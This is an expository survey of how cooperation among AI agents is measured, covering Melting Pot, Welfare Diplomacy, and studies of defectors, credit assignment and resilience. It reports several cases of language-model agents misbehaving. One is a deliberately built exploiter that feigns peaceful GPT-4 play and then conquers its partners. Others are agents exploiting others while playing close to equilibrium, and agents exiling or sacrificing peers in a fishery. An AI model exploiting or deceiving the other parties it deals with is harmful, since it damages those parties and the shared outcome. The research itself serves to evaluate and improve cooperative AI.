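In some scenarios, the focal agents are the majority and must deal with a few unfamiliar agents. In others, they are the minority and must adapt to how the background population behaves. A third kind of test fills every place with copies of one agent, to find out what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

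*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to more than 50 environments and 250 scenarios. Agapiou and colleagues wanted one clear score for all of these, and they explain that the total payoff of all players doesn't work because it is always zero in the zero-sum environments. The focal average works there because it leaves out the opponents' payoffs.

Leaving out the background agents, however, means that a focal agent can improve its score by taking from them. Suppose two focal agents share a fishery with four background agents:

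| | Restrained focal agents | Greedy focal agents |
|---|---|---|
| Each focal agent earns | 10 | 14 |
| Each background agent earns | 10 | 5 |
| Melting Pot's main score | 10 | 14 |
| Total payoff | 60 | 48 |
| Equality among background agents | 1 | 1 |

The greedy agents get the higher main score although they reduce the total by 12. Both versions of Melting Pot suggest secondary measures for such cases, including the background agents' average payoff and the equality of their payoffs. The average falls from 10 to 5, which shows the harm. Equality stays at 1 because all four lose the same amount, so it would detect only harm that falls unevenly.

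Leibo and colleagues used both measures to compare ordinary agents with prosocial ones, trained to maximise the average payoff of all players. On average, background agents earned more alongside prosocial agents. In chicken they earned far more, but their payoffs were somewhat less equal, probably because there weren't enough prosocial agents for every background agent to exploit. A high average payoff for background agents can therefore also be a sign that the focal agents are letting others exploit them.

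The comparison left out scenarios with a focal majority because they contain too few background agents to measure reliably. It therefore can't show whether a large population of new agents harms a small minority, which is a serious gap for anyone planning to deploy agents widely.

Overall, prosocial agents had lower main scores than ordinary agents. In the stag hunt, two kinds of prosocial agent did about as well as their ordinary versions in self-play, but much worse in the test scenarios, where defectors exploited them. However, in an environment where players must stop harvesting to clean a river, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random play.

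### Welfare Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power, negotiate in private and fight over 34 supply centres. The first to hold 18 wins, so one player's success is the others' failure. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, changed three rules to make shared success possible:

1. Each winter, players receive one welfare point for every supply centre they hold beyond the number of their military units.
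2. The game ends after a fixed number of years.
3. Players try to maximise their own welfare points, and there is no winner.

A player with five centres and two units earns 3 points that winter. Disbanding both units would raise this to 5 but leave the centres undefended.

Mukobi and colleagues measured cooperation by Nash welfare with a fallback of 0. They divided each player's points by the number of years, multiplied the seven results and took the seventh root. In their best plan for the group, the players divide the neutral centres peacefully and disband all their units in the first winter. Six players then earn 5 points a year and Italy earns 4, for a score of about 4.84. If six players shared the same total of 34 points a year and the seventh got none, the score would be 0.

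Several language models each played five ten-year games, with one model controlling all seven powers in each game. GPT-4 scored highest. It and Claude 2.0 beat a player that moved at random, but many of the others only matched that player or did worse. Scores tended to rise when players could exchange more messages.

Mukobi and colleagues built an exploiter to test whether this cooperation would survive an attack. It played like GPT-4 until the other players had ten or fewer units in total or three years had passed. Then it switched to a program trained to conquer territory in ordinary Diplomacy. Once an exploiter held more than ten centres, or two years remained, it went back to disbanding units and collecting points.

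They defined exploitability for a coalition of one or two players. For each coalition *C* they tried, they found the member who gained least by exploiting, then reported the coalition for which this smallest gain was largest:

exploitability = max over *C* of min over *i* in *C* of [*u*ᵢ(*C* exploits) − *u*ᵢ(nobody exploits)].

This measure follows the self-interested reading of exploitability, since it counts the attackers' gains and not their victims' losses. A single exploiter profited. Two exploiters together conquered more of the map, but exploitability fell because they had to share it and the formula counts only the less successful one. If one exploiter gains 5 points a year, and two exploiters gain 4 and 2, exploitability falls from 5 to 2 while the attackers' combined gain rises to 6. A lower figure for pairs therefore doesn't mean that the other players are safer from pairs than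 from a single exploiter.

The peaceful players hardly defended themselves. GPT-4, playing Turkey, wrote that it was "optimistic about our collective commitment to peace and welfare" just after Russia had captured all of Turkey's centres. The high welfare in games among copies of GPT-4 had not revealed this weakness.

Low exploitability does not guarantee high welfare, because equilibria of the same game can give players different payoffs. Mukobi and colleagues proved that a simplified game, in which each player has one unit and can hold two centres, has equilibria in which everyone disbands early and others in which everyone waits until the last winter. In a ten-year game with at least six players, disbanding in the first winter gives each player 20 points and waiting gives 11, but no player can gain by deviating alone from either plan. The early plan is harder to carry out because the other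 players must be ready to rebuild their armies and punish an attacker.

The scores are now mainly of historical interest because far stronger models have replaced the ones tested. Researchers still use the game, for example in *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026).

### What should a test with defectors measure?

A group's total payoff can reward agents for letting themselves be exploited, even when defectors are added to the group so that the score reflects exploitability as well as welfare. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma from earlier, two players who always cooperate earn 60 points together, as do two who play tit for tat. The table shows what happens when an agent that always defects replaces one player in each pair.

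| Remaining player | Total payoff | Remaining player's payoff | Defector's gain compared with cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 50 | 0 | 20 |
| Tit for tat | 23 | 9 | −16 |

The total is more than twice as high when the remaining player never retaliates. Tit for tat protects itself better and makes defection unprofitable, but its retaliation lowers the total. The last two columns therefore show more about resistance to defectors than the first does.

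*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by reporting payoffs separately for each kind of partner. Its trained agent earned nearly the cooperative payoff when playing with copies of itself and with an agent that always cooperated, and it defected against an agent that always defected.

Tests of larger groups more often report the effect on the whole population. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) placed persistent defectors in a population of 104 language-model agents that played five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. They compared cooperation and welfare in each round with a baseline of the same population without defectors. In this and three other scenarios, including an election and a financial crisis, small groups of agents that never changed their behaviour shifted the collective outcome,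 by amounts that varied with the scenario and the language model. But welfare could fall because agents sensibly retaliated as well as because defectors took advantage of them, so welfare alone doesn't show how well the remaining agents protected themselves.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a single agent playing the equilibrium strategy can make cooperation collapse throughout a group. It also warns that agents can play close to equilibrium while systematically exploiting others, so closeness to equilibrium is not evidence of safety.

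### Selfish agents in groups of up to 256

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, varied the proportion of selfish agents instead of adding a few fixed defectors. They asked three language models to write strategies for three games that would favour either the group or the individual, and then to turn those strategies into code. Welfare was the total payoff, rescaled so that 0% was the lowest total possible in the game and 100% the highest.

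In one public goods game, each player either keeps one point or contributes it. The game doubles all contributions and divides the result equally among everyone. In a group of four, a contributor gets back half a point and so loses half a point. In a group of 64, a contributor gets back only 1/32 of a point. In both cases, each contribution raises the group's total by one point.

No model was the most robust in every game. In the public goods game, welfare stayed high with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite even when every strategy was selfish, because its selfish strategies still cooperated quite often. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, welfare collapsed once the share of group-minded strategies fell to around 40%. But in a game about harvesting a shared resource, groups of 64 made up entirely of Gemini's group-minded strategies reached a welfare score of only about 50%, while the other two models'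 group-minded strategies did well at every group size.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of users with higher payoffs, to test whether cooperation can survive when people can make such switches. The table gives welfare at the end of the simulation.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
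| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

Selfish strategies took over in the large groups. Players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, so they couldn't single out a free rider for punishment.

The result can be very different if players can make agreements or respond to particular partners. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models, in every combination, on four social dilemmas. In some versions the players could meet repeatedly, hand their decisions to a mediator or sign contracts that paid for cooperation. The study rescaled payoffs so that 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate. It also simulated a population that gradually switched to the better-performing models.

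| | Average payoff, all models equally common | Average payoff after switching |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemma alone | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Copying the most successful agents lowered welfare in the plain dilemmas and raised it in the other versions. The same six models produced both results, so a welfare score depends on the rules of the interaction as much as on the agents.

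### Who deserves the credit?

Neither a group's welfare score nor its agents' individual payoffs show which agents produced the welfare. In the plain dilemmas of *CoopEval*, GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated. It earned −0.13 on average, while the others earned between 0.09 and 0.14, partly at its expense. A ranking by individual payoff puts GPT-4o last, although its cooperation raised the total. When the simulated population switched away from GPT-4o, everyone's payoffs fell.

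An evaluator could try to isolate an agent's contribution by replacing that agent, as Stone and colleagues do with teammates, and measuring how much the total changes. This can fail badly when agents' contributions depend on each other. In the collective risk game used by Willis and colleagues, a group of four avoids a disaster if at least two players contribute. Everyone then receives 2 points, and players who don't contribute always keep an extra point.

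| Contributors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | 4 | 3 | 10 | 9 | 8 |

Suppose three players contribute. Replacing any one of them with a free rider raises the total payoff from 9 to 10, so each appears to make the group worse off. But replacing all three lowers the total from 9 to 4. If only two contribute, replacing either one lowers the total by 7, so their individual effects add up to 14, more than the group's entire payoff of 10.

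The Shapley value, a standard solution from game theory, averages an agent's effect over every order in which the agents could join the group. In the case with three contributors, the first to join changes the total by −1, the second by 7 and the third by −1, so each gets an average credit of 5/3. These credits add up to the total change, but they depend on what the evaluator puts in an absent agent's place. Calculating them exactly can also require testing every subgroup, and 20 agents have more than a million.

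Leibo and colleagues note that credit is also a problem in training, because an agent rewarded for the group's results can learn to do very little while others earn the reward. They suggest this is one reason prosocial agents did badly in environments that required a lot of teamwork. Filling every place with copies of one agent removes the uncertainty about whose behaviour produced the score, but it penalises useful specialists. For example, a team of cooks may need a dishwasher, but a team made up only of dishwashers would produce no food.

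### Choosing which measures to report

If no single measure is enough, evaluators can report several. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) reports several for groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents playing a version of the apple game. An extra bot player always over-harvested, and the experimenters also removed random apples at set times. The researchers tracked the number of apples and surviving trees, how equally players consumed apples and how long they waited between apples.

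Each indicator's score compares its course during the disruption with a shared baseline, accounting for both the decline and the recovery. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four results, which gives low values extra influence. For example, scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.25 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.57.

People were more resilient than the GPT-4 agents. Communication helped the agents considerably but did not close the gap. The main difference was that people tended to leave the last apple on a tree. Equality and waiting times were similar for people and agents, so those two measures alone would not have shown this difference.

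Equality also fell slightly when players could communicate. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues think this was because the players were keeping the over-harvesting bot away from the apples. If so, the lower equality score was a sign of successful defence, and an evaluator who wanted to reward that defence would have to leave the bot out of the equality calculation.

Deciding whom to count matters even more when a group can remove its members. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five language-model agents governed a fishery and could exile one another. When fish were plentiful, self-government made the whole community's survival 22.5 percentage points more likely. When the fishery couldn't support everyone, that advantage disappeared, and agents sometimes sacrificed their peers or themselves. Suppose five agents earn 8 each, then exile one,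 who earns nothing while the other four earn 10 each. The average among the remaining agents rises from 8 to 10, but the total stays at 40. If the exiled agent still counts, the lowest payoff falls from 8 to 0.

Reporting the total, the lowest payoff and the number of survivors would show what happened in the fishery. *Beyond the high score* (2025) instead relates the scores of agents from a Melting Pot contest to the demands of each scenario, to build a profile of the agents' cooperative abilities.

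Using more measures makes a failure harder to hide, but they settle a ranking only if one group does at least as well on all of them. The experienced apple harvesters collected slightly more apples than the beginners but spent much more of their time knocking each other out of the game. Which group did better depends on how many apples it is worth giving up to reduce conflict. Combining the measures into one score requires choosing that trade-off, and the harmonic mean is only one of many possible choices.
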